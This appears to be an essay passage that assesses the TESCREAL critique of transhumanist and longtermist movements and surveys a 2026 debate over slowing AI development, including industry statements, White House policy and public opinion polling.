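In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The Extropians were optimistic American transhumanists of the 1990s, cosmists hope to spread intelligence through space, and the Rationalists are the community around Yudkowsky. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, funders and a vision of a posthuman utopia, and that this vision drives the race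 to build artificial general intelligence. They trace the vision to the eugenics of the early twentieth century. On this view, people who fear superintelligence and people who want to hurry it come from related movements. Both expect it to transform the universe, and they disagree mainly about how dangerous it is.

Much of this history is sound. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Bostrom co-founded an international transhumanist association in 1998, and both he and Yudkowsky wrote to the Extropians' mailing list. Verdon named his company Extropic. Bostrom's 2003 complaint about suns shining on empty rooms would also fit in an e/acc manifesto.

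In 2023, after Torres and Gebru had begun using the term TESCREAL, the sociologist James Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh replied that the thesis resembled a conspiracy theory and ignored left-wing transhumanists. Hughes once led the association that Bostrom co-founded, so he was defending his own movement. In the magazine *Asterisk*, Ozy Brennan objected that the acronym joins groups whose members often disagree. Andreessen instead put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, adopting a critic's label as the accelerationists had done before him.

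The thesis is much stronger as a claim about shared hopes than as a reason to reject them, because an idea with disreputable origins can still be right. Views with shared origins can also differ greatly today. An effective altruist who wants to halt the training of large models would support very different laws from an investor who wants no restrictions. The thesis also fits Land badly, since his ideas come mainly from Marx and French philosophy, and he does not promise anyone a utopia.

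In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare one text each from MIRI, Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by Gebru, which concentrates on present harms such as surveillance and bias. They conclude that all three camps treat AI's course as fixed, and so leave governments fewer options than they have. This describes Andreessen fairly well. But they also report that MIRI calls for an international halt or strict regulation, and that DAIR thinks communities can refuse harmful systems. Both positions assume that people can change what happens. One text from each camp also can't show what most members believe.

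### The dispute over pace in 2026

By autumn 2026, some of the people building AI were calling for slower development. Dario Amodei's September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment, and that Musk posted "Dario is right".

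So two men often called accelerationists sided, at least in public, with a company that many accelerationists consider excessively cautious. They risked little by making these statements, and the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are better evidence of what the companies will do. Wanting to pace development is also very different from wanting to stop it. In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei rejected a pause even as Anthropic delayed its next model.

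The White House, like the accelerationists, opposed slowing down, though not necessarily for the same reasons. The Los Angeles Times reported that President Trump opposed it because he feared that China would gain an advantage. A government can reach that position without any view about the destiny of intelligence, and would have to reconsider it if China agreed to slow down too. Land would not have to reconsider, because he wants the process to escape the control of every government.

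Trump and technology executives agreed at the end of September on voluntary measures, including independent evaluations of models and regular meetings on good practice. El Balad noted that the agreement created no binding federal rules. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent of Americans wanted to require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Since 69 per cent also thought it important to keep competing with China, many people evidently want both the standards and the competition.

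Voters who want stricter rules have no obvious party to support. Labow reports that 23 per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent thought neither party would do a good job.
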